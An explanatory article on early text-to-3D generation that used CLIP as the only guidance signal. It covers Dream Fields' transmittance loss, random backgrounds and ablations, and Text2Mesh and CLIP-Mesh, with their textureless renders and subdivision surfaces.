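# CLIP as the Only Training Signal in Early Text-to-3D and Text-to-Video Generation

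## How an image-text model can be used to build a 3D object

Text-to-3D generation produces a three-dimensional computer model, like those used in games and films, from a written description. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups built systems that did this without training on captioned 3D models. These systems connected words to shapes using CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A few groups used the same method to generate short videos.

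To build an object from the caption "a sculpture of a rooster", the program starts with a haze of random density and colour inside an empty box. It renders a picture of the haze from a random camera position around it and computes the picture's CLIP score against the caption, which is low at first. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each number that describes the haze would raise or lower the score, and shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that raises it. The cycle repeats from a new random camera position. Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, ran a loop of this kind for that caption and many others, and found that 2,000 to 20,000 cycles were enough for most objects. By then the pictures score well, and the haze may have become something that a person would also call a rooster. This is not guaranteed,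 because the loop scores only pictures and does not test the shape itself.

### CLIP and its score

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Its image encoder $g$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and its text encoder $h$ turns a text into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and one can treat them as arrows in a space with several hundred dimensions. The CLIP similarity of an image $I$ and a text $y$ is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

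$$s(I,y)=\frac{g(I)\cdot h(y)}{\|g(I)\|\,\|h(y)\|}$$

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

To train the encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They searched for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. At first they trained a network to predict the caption of each image word for word, which turned out to be slow to learn. They switched to an easier task, that of picking out which caption belongs to which image. At each step the encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in practice) and the program computes all $N^2$ similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$. Training then minimizes

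$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model favours the best match, and is also learned during training. The loss falls when the embeddings in the $N$ true pairs move closer together and those in the $N^2-N$ false pairs move apart.

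CLIP's training loss rewards the encoders for representing whatever distinguishes an image's caption from the others in the batch. If the number of heads on a rooster never helps match an image to its caption, training does little to make the encoders represent it. The training images also came from the web, where probably few pictures looked like the half-formed renders an optimizer produces while building an object, so CLIP has to extrapolate to score those renders.

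Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Most 3D work used those whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. The number at the end of each name is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than ViT-B/16. Both take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The 3D systems leave CLIP's weights frozen and change only the object.

### Radiance fields and meshes

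The program must represent the object as numbers. Most early systems used either a radiance field or a triangle mesh.

A radiance field, in the form that Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, gave it, is a function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density $\sigma$ and a colour $c$. A small neural network plays the part of the function, so the object exists only as the weights of that network. (Jain and colleagues dropped the viewing direction, which they did not find useful.) To render a pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through the scene, samples the field at $N$ points along it, and adds up the colours:

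$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i\left(1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}\right)c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance between neighbouring samples. The bracketed term is the opacity of segment $i$, which ranges from 0 for empty space to nearly 1 for solid matter. $T_i$ is the transmittance, the fraction of light that passes through everything in front of that segment.

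One picture leaves the arrangement of matter along each ray almost completely open. If a ray passes through a half-opaque red segment and then meets a solid blue one, each contributes half its colour and the pixel is purple, but a single solid purple surface would give exactly the same pixel. Only pictures from other angles can resolve the ambiguity. Mildenhall and colleagues used such pictures, fitting each field to photographs with known camera positions (100 of them for one synthetic drum kit) by minimizing the squared difference between rendered and true pixel colours. With only a caption, there are no photographs to compare against, so the CLIP score has to replace that whole comparison.

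A mesh is a list of points, called vertices, joined into triangles that form a surface. Its colours are stored in a texture map, a flat image that the renderer wraps around the surface. *CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts with a sphere of 600 vertices and a texture of random values. It also optimizes a normal map, a second image that changes how the surface reflects light without changing its shape. Game engines and modelling software work with meshes directly, whereas a radiance field must be converted first. A mesh also stores shape and colour separately, so a program can hold one fixed and change the other. But the triangles stay joined as they were at the start, so a sphere can stretch into a bottle but cannot form a mug's handle, which needs a hole.

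### From the score back to the shape

Write $\theta$ for all the numbers that describe the object (network weights, or vertices and texture), $p$ for a camera pose and $I(\theta,p)$ for the picture rendered from there. The systems that build a whole object from a caption then share one objective, the average CLIP similarity over random poses:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\,s(I(\theta,p),\,y)\,\big]$$

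Jain and colleagues sampled one new pose at each step, so the averaging over views happened across steps, while Khalid and colleagues averaged over a batch of views within each step. Both methods assume that the same sentence fits the object from every side. This is reasonable for a bowl but less so for a rooster, whose face isn't visible from behind. The same assumption later led to the repeated-view artifact, where the same feature appears on several sides of one object.

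Improving $\theta$ requires the gradient of the score, which by the chain rule splits at the picture:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is computed by backpropagating through CLIP's image encoder, and it gives the colour change at each pixel that would raise the score. The second factor converts these pixel changes into changes to the object, which requires a differentiable renderer.

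Radiance field rendering is differentiable without modification, because the rendering sum is a smooth function of every density and colour in it. If a pixel should be redder, the optimizer uses the gradient to redden the segments along its ray, in proportion to how visible each one is, and at the same time lowers the density of whatever is in front of something red.

Useful gradients are harder to get for a mesh. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes the renderer that Khalid and colleagues used. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, who wrote it, locate much of the difficulty at the object's outline, where a pixel shows either the object or the background and flips from one to the other as a vertex moves. The flip has no useful derivative, so they use antialiasing, a standard graphics technique that blends the two colours in pixels that an edge crosses.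 The blend changes smoothly as the vertex moves, so the gradient can reach the vertex. Khalid and colleagues rendered at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrank the picture to CLIP's input size, partly because more blended pixels make this gradient less noisy.

CLIP evaluates only the rendered image, so its gradient carries no information about depth. A darker patch in the render could equally come from a dent in the surface or from dark paint. Whether the optimizer produces a dent or paint depends on the renderer, the step sizes and any extra constraints the designers add.

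### Why researchers tried it, and where the idea came from

CLIP was attractive because 3D data was scarce. Khalid and colleagues count about 50 object categories each in ShapeNet and CO3D, two standard collections of 3D objects, against 21,000 in the image collection ImageNet-21K and the 500,000 search queries used to collect CLIP's training data. The last figure somewhat overstates the number of objects CLIP covers, since the query list contains every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and most words do not name objects. Even so, a generator trained on ShapeNet had no way to produce a snail made of baguette, one of the captions that Jain and colleagues tried, while CLIP could at least score how well an image matched that caption.

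Adjusting an input until a frozen network responds strongly was already an established technique. Jain and colleagues name DeepDream as their main inspiration, a 2015 method by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka that changed an image to excite chosen parts of an image classifier. In 2018 Mordvintsev and others used a similar procedure to paint textures onto fixed 3D shapes. After CLIP came out, artists and programmers replaced the classifier with CLIP's score. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, public since April 2021, that starts from random pixels and adjusts an image generator's internal code over 400 steps until the picture fits the prompt. CLIPDraw adjusted pen strokes instead, without a generator. By September 2021 the approach was being used on meshes. *ClipMatrix* (Jetchev, 2021) turned a 3D model into a "green witch" with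 tentacles in 600 steps, which took twenty minutes on one graphics card.

### Adversarial images and augmentation

The image work had already run into a serious problem with adversarial images, which score highly for a text although a person sees little or no connection between the two. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed in *FuseDream* how easily these arise. In one test, they altered a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and its CLIP score rose sharply. In another, they started an image generator from a picture of a dog and optimized for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture stayed a dog with slightly different colours.

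The second test is more worrying for 3D. Its generator had learned from a large set of photographs and could produce almost nothing but natural-looking images, yet the optimizer still raised the score without producing a cat. A radiance field has no such restriction. *Text2Mesh* (Michel, Bar-On and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with meshes, where simply maximizing the score produced noise. It describes CLIP's embedding space as full of false positives, in which a degenerate image lies close to a valid text.

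The standard defence is augmentation, a random change to the rendered image before CLIP scores it: a crop, a shift, a new background, a tilt in perspective. The program then maximizes the average score over many changed copies $I'$,

$$s_{\text{aug}}(I,y)=\mathbb{E}_{I'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I)}\big[s(I',y)\big]$$

where $\pi(\cdot\mid I)$ is the set of allowed changes with their probabilities. A pattern of pixels tuned to fool CLIP in one exact position tends to fail when the image shifts, while a cat remains a cat. With this score the dog in Liu and colleagues' test did become a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by about as much as before, whereas raising the plain score had not raised the averaged one. Crowson and colleagues give a more mundane reason for the same technique, which is that the gradient from a single image is noisy and averaging steadies it.

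In 3D, rendering the object from random camera angles is itself an augmentation, and a stronger one than any crop because it shows the object's other sides. How much it helps depends on the range of angles. When Jain and colleagues used a narrow range, they tended to get flat, billboard-like objects.

### Testing the result with R-Precision

A high CLIP score is weak evidence of an object's quality after thousands of optimization steps to raise that score, and there was no reference 3D object to compare the result with. Jain and colleagues borrowed a test from text-to-image research called R-Precision. An image-text model ranks a fixed list of captions by their similarity to a render of each finished object, and R-Precision is the share of objects whose own caption ranks first. Their list had 153 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so random guessing would succeed about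 0.65% of the time. The original photographs scored 77% with ViT-B/32 as the ranking model, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. For the test to mean much, the ranking model should be a held-out encoder, one not used in the optimization. Even then, the test only evaluates rendered images, so an object can pass by being recognizable from the test angle, whatever its shape.

### Three meanings of "CLIP alone"

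Claims that a system uses only CLIP can mean different things. In *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, Lee and Chang (2022) use the term *pure CLIP guidance* only for methods that use no 3D data and no trained model other than CLIP. These methods may still use hand-written penalties, for instance against filling the whole scene with fog. Their main example is Dream Fields, by Jain and colleagues.

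CLIP-Forge and CLIP-NeRF use CLIP as the only text signal in a trained generator. The generator has already learned from a collection of objects what plausible shapes look like, and CLIP steers it towards one that fits the text. This makes nonsense shapes less likely but limits the system to the categories in the collection.

Text2Mesh uses CLIP as its main loss, alongside hand-set constraints. The most important constraint is a finished mesh that the user supplies. The method colours this mesh and moves its vertices in or out by at most 0.1, with the whole object scaled to fit in a box of side 1. It uses no pretrained generator, so it comes close to pure guidance by Lee and Chang's criterion. But a good-looking vase from Text2Mesh is weak evidence that CLIP can be used to learn shape, because the vase's basic shape came from the supplied mesh.

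Strictly speaking, CLIP-Mesh counts as pure CLIP guidance only when the second network in its full method is switched off. That network, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, converts the caption's embedding into the embedding of a fitting image, which gives the renders another target to match. Khalid and colleagues nevertheless write that they rely only on a pretrained CLIP model, and Lee and Chang discuss CLIP-Mesh alongside Dream Fields.

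The extra network is a diffusion model, a type that DreamFusion would soon use in place of CLIP. Chao and Gingold (2023), in *Text-guided Image-and-Shape Editing and Generation*, describe how such models work. Training takes a real image $x_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ (its weights are also written $\theta$) to recover the noise by minimizing $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. The step number $t$ sets how much noise is added, up to the point where nothing of the image is left. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. (The network in CLIP-Mesh does this with embeddings instead of images.) A network can predict the noise only if it has learned what images usually look like. CLIP's loss doesn't require this, since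 it compares images with captions and contains no term for how likely an image is.

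## Dream Fields: a radiance field fitted to a caption

Dream Fields grew out of DietNeRF, a method that Ajay Jain and two co-authors developed in 2021 for fitting a radiance field to only a handful of photographs. DietNeRF rendered the scene from new angles and used CLIP to check that each render had the same content as the photographs, on the principle that "a bulldozer is a bulldozer from any perspective". Dream Fields, which Jain and colleagues released that December, uses no photographs and instead compares each render with a caption.

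Without photographs, very little constrains the shape of a radiance field. Much of the paper therefore describes the extra rules that Jain and colleagues added to the basic loop of rendering and scoring, and the faults that made them necessary.

### What the CLIP score produced without extra rules

When Jain and colleagues maximized only the CLIP score, for captions such as "a large blue bird standing next to a painting of flowers", the pictures scored well but looked wrong to people. Semi-transparent clumps of density floated in space, some of them directly in front of the camera, and the scene spread over the whole frame instead of forming one object. The colours and textures suited the caption, but the shapes underneath were unrealistic. On a conference poster, Jain and colleagues call such results degenerate geometry, meaning shapes that score well when rendered but are not coherent solid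 objects. Lee and Chang also got floating clouds from a differently built radiance field when they switched off their safeguards, so the fault does not seem to come from one particular network.

When a radiance field is fitted to photographs, a clump of density at the wrong depth gives some pixels the wrong colour, and the optimizer removes it. A caption doesn't specify the colour of any pixel, so the clump can be anywhere as long as each rendered image still matches the text.

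The paper does not trace each fault to its own cause, but the rendering formula and the objective explain much of why they occur. Haze, for example, is easy to produce. Dream Fields samples each ray at 192 points. If density times spacing, $\sigma\delta$, is 0.01 at every point, each segment is only 1% opaque, but just $e^{-1.92}\approx0.15$ of the light passes along the whole ray. A haze this thin can colour a picture almost as strongly as a solid surface. It also gives the optimizer more ways to adjust each pixel, since every point along the ray contributes to the colour, not only the frontmost one.

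Material close to a camera changes that camera's image a lot but has little effect on most other images. Dream Fields places its cameras four units from the centre of the scene, and a patch half a unit from a camera covers 64 times as much of the frame as the same patch at the centre. If many cameras had such patches in front of them, every image could match the caption even if the scene contained nothing that made sense from all sides.

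The filled frame probably reflects CLIP's training images. Web photographs seldom show an object floating in empty space, and nothing in the objective rewards leaving space empty, so a background of extra feathers or flowers barely lowers the score and may even raise it.

Plausible texture on an implausible shape has a simpler explanation. Recolouring a point changes the pixel directly, whereas changing the shape helps only if the new outline matches the caption better. As long as recolouring keeps raising the CLIP score, the shape can stay roughly the same.

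### Cameras on all sides

At every step, the program picks a random camera direction from the full circle around the scene, always 30 degrees above the horizontal. This discourages the flat billboards that a narrow range of angles produces. If the cameras cover only a 90-degree arc, a billboard that faces the middle of the arc never looks narrower than 71% of its true width ($\cos 45°$), and CLIP may well score the slightly squeezed picture as highly as the original. A full circle includes directions from which the billboard is edge-on and almost disappears.

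Jain and colleagues tested this with the caption "A bird that has many colors on it." They optimized one version from a single direction and others from arcs of 90, 180 and 360 degrees. The bird looked realistic from the front in every version. From the sides and from behind, the versions with narrow arcs had obvious faults, and the full circle gave the best result. The comparison uses pictures of only one bird and has no scores, but it is consistent with the geometry of the billboard.

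A full circle of cameras does not prevent the repeated-view artifact.

### The transmittance loss

The rule against haze and filled frames limits how much light the scene may block. For each pixel, the program computes the transmittance of the whole ray:

$$T=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\delta_i\Big)$$

It then averages this over the picture. Writing $\bar T(\theta,p)$ for the average, the total loss is

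$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=-s(I(\theta,p),y)-\lambda\,\min\big(\tau,\bar T(\theta,p)\big)$$

The first term is the negative of the CLIP score, since the program minimizes the loss. The second term falls as the picture becomes more transparent and stops falling once the average transmittance reaches the target $\tau$, which Jain and colleagues set at 88%. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term relative to the first.

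For example, let $\lambda=0.5$, the value Lee and Chang chose when they reused this loss. A ray that hits a solid bird has $T=0$, and a ray that misses it has $T=1$.

| Scene | Average transmittance | Transmittance term |
|---|---|---|
| Solid bird over 30% of the frame | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Solid bird over 12% of the frame | 0.88 | −0.44 |
| Solid bird over 5% of the frame | 0.95 | −0.44 |
| Even fog that blocks 12% of the light on every ray | 0.88 | −0.44 |

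Shrinking the bird from 30% of the frame to 12% lowers the loss by 0.09. This is a large change relative to the CLIP score, which Jain and colleagues plotted only from −0.1 to 0.3 when they graphed their loss. Shrinking the bird further gains nothing, so below 12% the CLIP score alone determines the size. The average transmittance stayed close to the target throughout the runs they tracked, so the 88% target largely determined the object's size. When they varied the target for a caption about a frosted cake, the size of the cake changed with it.

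The loss also penalises added matter most on a clear ray and hardly at all on an opaque one, because a little extra matter lowers $T$ in proportion to $T$ itself. This favours a compact object over matter spread thinly across the frame. But the preference disappears once average $T$ reaches the target, and the even fog in the example then does as well as the solid bird.

Setting the transmittance target at 88% from the start can empty the scene. The quickest way to raise transmittance is to remove density everywhere, and once the scene is empty, changing its colours no longer affects the picture, so CLIP provides almost no useful gradient. The target therefore starts at 40% and rises to 88% over the first 500 iterations. Jain and colleagues call this gradual increase essential for preventing completely transparent scenes.

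The right target also depends on the camera. An object's area in the picture grows with the square of the focal length $f$ and shrinks with the square of the distance $d$, so Dream Fields scales the permitted opacity $1-\tau$ in proportion to $f^2/d^2$. For example, doubling the camera's distance would reduce the permitted opacity from 12% to 3%.

### Random backgrounds

With a plain white or black background, the average transmittance approached its target, but the scene stayed foggy because the optimizer had spread density into the background. Jain and colleagues therefore put a new random background behind the scene at every step. Each background was noise, a checkerboard or a random texture, and they blurred it by a random amount.

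If $C$ is the colour that the scene contributes to a pixel and $B$ is the background colour there, the finished pixel is

$$C'=C+T\,B$$

A fog with $T=0.88$ everywhere lets 88% of the checkerboard through, while a solid bird completely hides the part behind it. The optimizer also cannot tune a haze to blend with the background, because the pattern keeps changing.

Using random backgrounds without the transmittance loss causes the opposite problem. For the caption "an illustration of a pumpkin on the vine", the optimizer filled the scene with opaque material, which hid the distracting background. Both safeguards are needed because random backgrounds lower the score of anything half-transparent, while the transmittance loss penalizes covering too much of the frame. A small opaque object is one of the few results that do well on both.

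The program also crops each picture at random from 168 to 154 pixels per side before CLIP scores it. This is a mild version of the augmentation common in image work.

### Bounds, centring and the network

Jain and colleagues kept material away from the camera by setting the density to zero outside a cube with sides two units long. The cube's corners are about 1.7 units from its centre and the cameras are four units from the centre, so no material can be closer to a camera than about 2.3 units. The limit also improves the rendering, because all 192 samples on a ray fall in the stretch where material can exist. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) later confined its radiance field to a sphere because density would otherwise fill the space very close to the camera. DreamFusion used a diffusion model instead of CLIP, so this fault is not specific to CLIP.

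Origin tracking keeps the cameras circling the object when it drifts. CLIP's training photographs often show their subject off-centre, so an object can sit away from the middle of the scene without lowering its CLIP score. At each step, the program updates a running estimate of the density's centre of mass, using 99.9% of the old estimate and 0.1% of the new measurement, and shifts the camera rays to match.

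The changes to the network mostly keep the optimization from stalling. In a nearly transparent scene, the gradients become very small. The original NeRF network makes this worse by using ReLU, which outputs zero and passes back no gradient when its input is negative. If the computed density of a region falls below zero, the region can stay empty permanently. Jain and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth functions. Softplus, which produces the density, is always above zero, so an empty region can still fill up. They also added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and a step that rescales the values inside the network, which helped with difficult captions. Their network has 280,000 weights, compared with 494,000 in the original.

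Dream Fields also changes the network's inputs in two ways. To represent fine detail, a radiance field network receives the values of many waves at each point instead of the point's three coordinates. In the original NeRF, these waves run along the three axes of the scene, which left visible bands in the results. Dream Fields uses waves in random directions instead. Its network also ignores the viewing direction, which the poster lists among the fixes for bad geometry. If colours depended on direction, one flat surface could show a different picture to each camera.

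### How much each safeguard added

Jain and colleagues measured the safeguards by starting from a simplified NeRF and adding the changes one at a time. For each version, they generated two objects, from different random seeds, for each of the 153 COCO captions. They optimized each object for 10,000 iterations with CLIP ViT-B/16, stopping there because longer runs gave worse results on the test that followed. In that test, they rendered the object from 45 degrees above the horizontal, an elevation not used during optimization, and ranked the captions by how well they matched the image according to CLIP ViT-B/32. They had tuned the settings by eye on captions outside the test set.

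| Version (each line adds to the one above) | R-Precision under CLIP B/32 (%) |
|---|---|
| Simplified NeRF | 31.4 |
| Smoothed position waves | 29.7 |
| Finer waves in random directions | 24.2 |
| Random crops | 25.8 |
| Transmittance loss | 23.7 |
| Random backgrounds | 44.1 |
| New network | 52.0 |
| Scene bounds | 65.4 |
| Origin tracking | 59.8 |

Each figure has a standard error between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points. Without a transmittance loss, random backgrounds or scene bounds, the simplified NeRF did nearly fifty times better than random guessing. An image-text model can evidently match pictures of a badly formed object to their caption quite often, so the rest of the table is only indirect evidence about shape.

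The transmittance loss did not help while the background was plain. The score fell from 25.8 to 23.7, which is within the error. Adding random backgrounds then raised it by 20 points, the largest gain in the table. Scene bounds added another 13 points and the new network added 8. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, a different order might have produced different gains.

Two of the changes that lowered the score stayed in the system. The finer waves made the pictures look better, according to Jain and colleagues, and removed the bias towards structures along the axes. Origin tracking lowered the score by 5.6 points. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points if we treat the two sets of objects as independent, so the drop may be due to chance. With a second ranking model, LiT, which was trained on 3.6 billion captioned images, the drop was 4.3 points on the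 same objects. Origin tracking may have little effect on whether a picture is recognizable and may help in some other way.

The table does not include random backgrounds without a transmittance loss, but a separate comparison does. That comparison used random backgrounds throughout, LiT to guide the optimization, CLIP ViT-B/32 for ranking, and one object per caption.

| Rule for keeping space empty | R-Precision (%) |
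|---|---|
| None | 35.3 |
| CLIP score multiplied by average transmittance, no target | 34.6 |
| Random noise added to the density | 47.7 |
| Push each ray towards fully clear or fully blocked | 50.3 |
| CLIP score multiplied by transmittance, capped at the target | 62.1 |
| Transmittance added to the loss, capped at the target | 62.1 |

Noise discourages haze because it often turns a small density into zero but leaves a large one mostly intact. The rule that pushes each ray toward fully clear or fully blocked adds a penalty proportional to the average of $\log T+\log(1-T)$, where $T$ is the ray's transmittance. This penalty is lowest when $T$ is near 0 or 1, so it also discourages haze, but it does not limit how many rays are blocked and can still fill the scene with solid material. The two methods' scores differ by less than the error of about four points on each score.

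The cap on transmittance matters more than the choice between adding and multiplying. Multiplying the CLIP score by transmittance was no better than having no transmittance rule until the cap was included, which raised the result by 27.5 points. The cap is a hand-chosen number, the share of the frame that should stay empty, and it accounts for nearly all the improvement over no rule. Jain and colleagues preferred to add the transmittance term because the product was sensitive to its settings. Multiplying also has the wrong effect when the CLIP score is negative, because lowering the transmittance then improves the loss.

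The neural network itself acted as a safeguard. For comparison, Jain and colleagues optimized a scene without a network, storing it in a grid of $128^3$ cells, each with its own colour and opacity. Even with the transmittance loss, the augmentations and the scene bounds, the grid filled with thin haze and reached only 37.0%, against 59.8% for the radiance field. Specks form easily in a grid because the optimizer can change one cell without changing its neighbours, whereas each weight in a network affects many points. The grid also stores about 8.4 million numbers, compared with the network's 280,000 weights, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the smaller number may have made the objects smoother. Lee and Chang later got much better scores from a grid with different safeguards, so this result does not show that grids are unsuitable in general.

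An even less constrained version, a single flat image with its own transparency, also stayed noisy despite the transmittance loss and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

The best result, 68.3%, came from LiT guidance with 20,000 iterations and larger renders. At the original settings, LiT scored 59.5%, almost the same as CLIP. People later disputed how much of the visual quality came from LiT.

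### Time and cost

Ten thousand iterations took about 72 minutes on eight cores of Google's TPU chips. Jain and colleagues put the cost at $3 to $4 per object, so one line of the 306-object ablation cost roughly $1,000. The radiance field was the bottleneck because rendering a 168-by-168-pixel picture with 192 samples per ray requires 5.4 million evaluations of the small network, and the program must then send gradients back through them, while CLIP has only one small picture to process.

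The objects in the figures often took longer. Jain and colleagues show their rooster sculpture after 4,000, 8,000, 24,000 and 100,000 iterations. Longer runs added detail, but not all of it was realistic, and floating text appeared in some scenes.

### Where the solidity came from

The same CLIP model guided every version in the main ablation, so the rise from 31.4% to 59.8% came from changes to the rules and the network. Choices that were the same for every caption also determined several basic properties of the finished object. The transmittance target set its size, and the cube and the origin tracking kept it in place. Random backgrounds made it opaque, because they showed through any part that was not.

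The rules contain no information about birds or pumpkins, so everything specific to the caption had to come through CLIP's gradient, including whatever was right about an object's outline. It is less clear how tightly CLIP constrained that outline. When Jain and colleagues changed only the random seed, a caption about a bus produced a bus squashed into a cube in one run and a long one in another, though colours and textures often stayed similar across seeds. Their snails had eye stalks, but the stalks grew out of the shell. This suggests that CLIP's gradient was better at producing the right parts and surfaces than at arranging them correctly.

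The rules could not correct this, because they only exclude certain kinds of bad shape. A solid ball with a good picture of a bird painted on every side would satisfy all of them, since it would be opaque, compact and centred, and the view from each camera would show a bird.

Poole and colleagues later tested the shape separately. They rebuilt Dream Fields with their own radiance field and used CLIP ViT-B/32 to rank the captions twice, once from colour renders and once from textureless renders, which show only shading. CLIP ranked the right caption first for 78.6% of the objects in colour, but for only 1.3%, or about two of 153, from shading alone. Their version used a different network and rendering method, so the original might have scored somewhat differently. CLIP may also be worse at recognizing grey, untextured objects in general, but from shading alone it still ranked the right caption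 first for 42.5% of the objects that Poole and colleagues had made with a diffusion model.

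## Text2Mesh and CLIP-Mesh: texture in place of shape

Dream Fields used a single network to produce both density and colour, so it is hard to tell how much of a convincing picture came from the shape and how much from the surface. Text2Mesh and CLIP-Mesh use meshes, which keep shape and colour separate. This makes it easier to see the texture-only solution, in which the surface colours match the caption but the shape is wrong or generic. Text2Mesh (December 2021) restyles a model that the user supplies, and CLIP-Mesh (March 2022) builds the whole object from a sphere.

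### ClipMatrix, a forerunner

Jetchev's ClipMatrix, released three months before Text2Mesh, had already used CLIP to restyle a mesh. It started from SMPL-X, a ready-made model of the human body with about 10,000 vertices, and optimized the body's proportions, a small shift for each vertex, a texture map, and the lighting and material. At every step it picked a random camera and a random body pose, so that the result would fit the prompt from any side and in any posture. It also penalized irregular meshes.

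Users could give several prompts and assign each one its own set of cameras. For example, one set pointed at the head and used the prompt "head of undead sorcerer". A prompt could also apply to the mesh without its texture, as "suction valves and tentacles" did for the green witch's body. The results depended heavily on the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. Jetchev considered this acceptable for an artist who picks out the good results, but too unstable for automatic use.

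### How Text2Mesh restyles a surface

Text2Mesh works on almost any mesh, including badly built ones with gaps and stray edges. Michel and colleagues store the style in a small neural network. It takes the position $p$ of a vertex and returns a colour $c_p$ and a distance $d_p$. The program gives the vertex that colour and moves it by that distance along the surface normal $n_p$, the direction that points straight out of the surface:

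$$p'=p+d_p\,n_p,\qquad -0.1<d_p<0.1$$

Such small shifts are enough to add knitted loops to a vase, but not to turn the vase into a jug.

Text2Mesh converts each position into 256 cosine and sine values before passing it to the network, using $\gamma(p)=[\cos(2\pi Bp),\sin(2\pi Bp)]$, where $B$ is a matrix of random numbers. Larger numbers in $B$ give shorter waves and finer detail, so the user can control how coarse the style is. Four layers process these values, and the network then splits into one branch for colour and one for distance. The weights in the last layer of each branch start at zero, so the mesh is grey and undeformed at first.

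To choose camera positions, the program renders the bare mesh from all around and uses the view with the highest CLIP score as an anchor. For a camel, the scores ranged only from 0.20 to 0.35. At each step, the program then renders five views from random directions around the anchor, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, so it rarely renders the object from behind.

CLIP receives three versions of each view. One is the coloured mesh with a random tilt in perspective. Another is a random crop of the coloured mesh, covering only 10% of the picture, which directs the optimization towards small details. The last is a similar crop of a textureless render, with the whole mesh in grey. For each version, the program averages the embeddings of the five views. Writing these averages as $\bar e$ and the prompt's embedding as $h(y)$, it maximizes

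$$\cos(\bar e_{\text{full}},h(y))+\cos(\bar e_{\text{crop}},h(y))+\cos(\bar e_{\text{grey}},h(y))$$

The last term is the main safeguard against texture-only solutions. The grey picture contains no painted colour, so this term can rise only if vertices move. DreamFusion later used textureless renders for the same purpose. A run of 1,500 steps took about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### What happened without each safeguard

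Michel and colleagues tested their method with one part removed at a time, using a candle and the prompt "Candle made of bark".

| Removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The network (the program adjusts each vertex directly) | Noisy, arbitrary bumps |
| All augmentations | A style unrelated to the prompt |
| The wave values | No fine detail |
| The small crops | Little of the detail that makes bark recognizable |
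| The textureless renders | Relief imitated with painted shading |
| The supplied mesh (a flat plane takes its place) | A flat picture with a high CLIP score |

The complete method had the highest CLIP score, so for this candle the score and the visual quality partly agreed. But the flat plane also scored well, although it was not shaped like a candle, because the optimizer had painted an image on its surface.

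In a further comparison, the network could change only the colours, and it painted shadows and highlights that imitated relief. Michel and colleagues describe the result as flat and unrealistic, yet its CLIP score was close to that of the complete method.

Conversely, when the network could only move vertices, it used shape in place of colour, making hollows and ridges that cast shadows where the prompt called for dark patches. In an extreme case elsewhere in the paper, the bat emblem on a human figure styled with a Batman prompt is a deep hollow in the chest. The geometry was better when the network could also change colour, because it no longer needed shadows to produce dark patches.

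The supplied mesh also did not always keep the object recognizable. With the prompt "stained glass", the optimizer covered a dragon in a pattern that largely hid it. Adding the object's name to the prompt ("stained glass dragon") solved this.

### Ratings from people

No other method restyled arbitrary meshes from text at the time, so Michel and colleagues adapted VQGAN-CLIP as a baseline. The baseline started from a render of the mesh and generated an image inside the object's outline. Fifty-seven people rated the results from 1 to 5 for eight combinations of object and style.

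| Question | VQGAN-CLIP | Text2Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| How natural does the result look? | 2.83 | 3.90 |
| How well does it match the original object? | 3.60 | 4.04 |
| How well does it match the style? | 2.59 | 3.91 |

Control questions, in which the picture and the text did not match, averaged 1.16, so the participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Text2Mesh's lead was largest for style. But the baseline was a flat picture with no 3D shape, and the participants judged pictures, so the ratings are weak evidence about the relief. The colour-only version of Text2Mesh would have been a more informative baseline, since it had nearly the same CLIP score and no relief.

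### CLIP-Mesh and its smooth surface

CLIP-Mesh gets no finished model from the user, so it relies more on its constraints. The 600 vertices of its starting sphere are control points for a Loop subdivision surface, a standard way to get a smooth surface from a coarse mesh, and the renderer draws this smooth surface. One round of subdivision splits each triangle into four and moves the vertices to weighted averages of their neighbours. Repeating this forever would produce a perfectly smooth surface. A differentiable formula gives that end result directly from the control points, so gradients can pass through it. Moving a control point outward raises a gentle bulge instead of a spike, and triangles are less likely to flip over.

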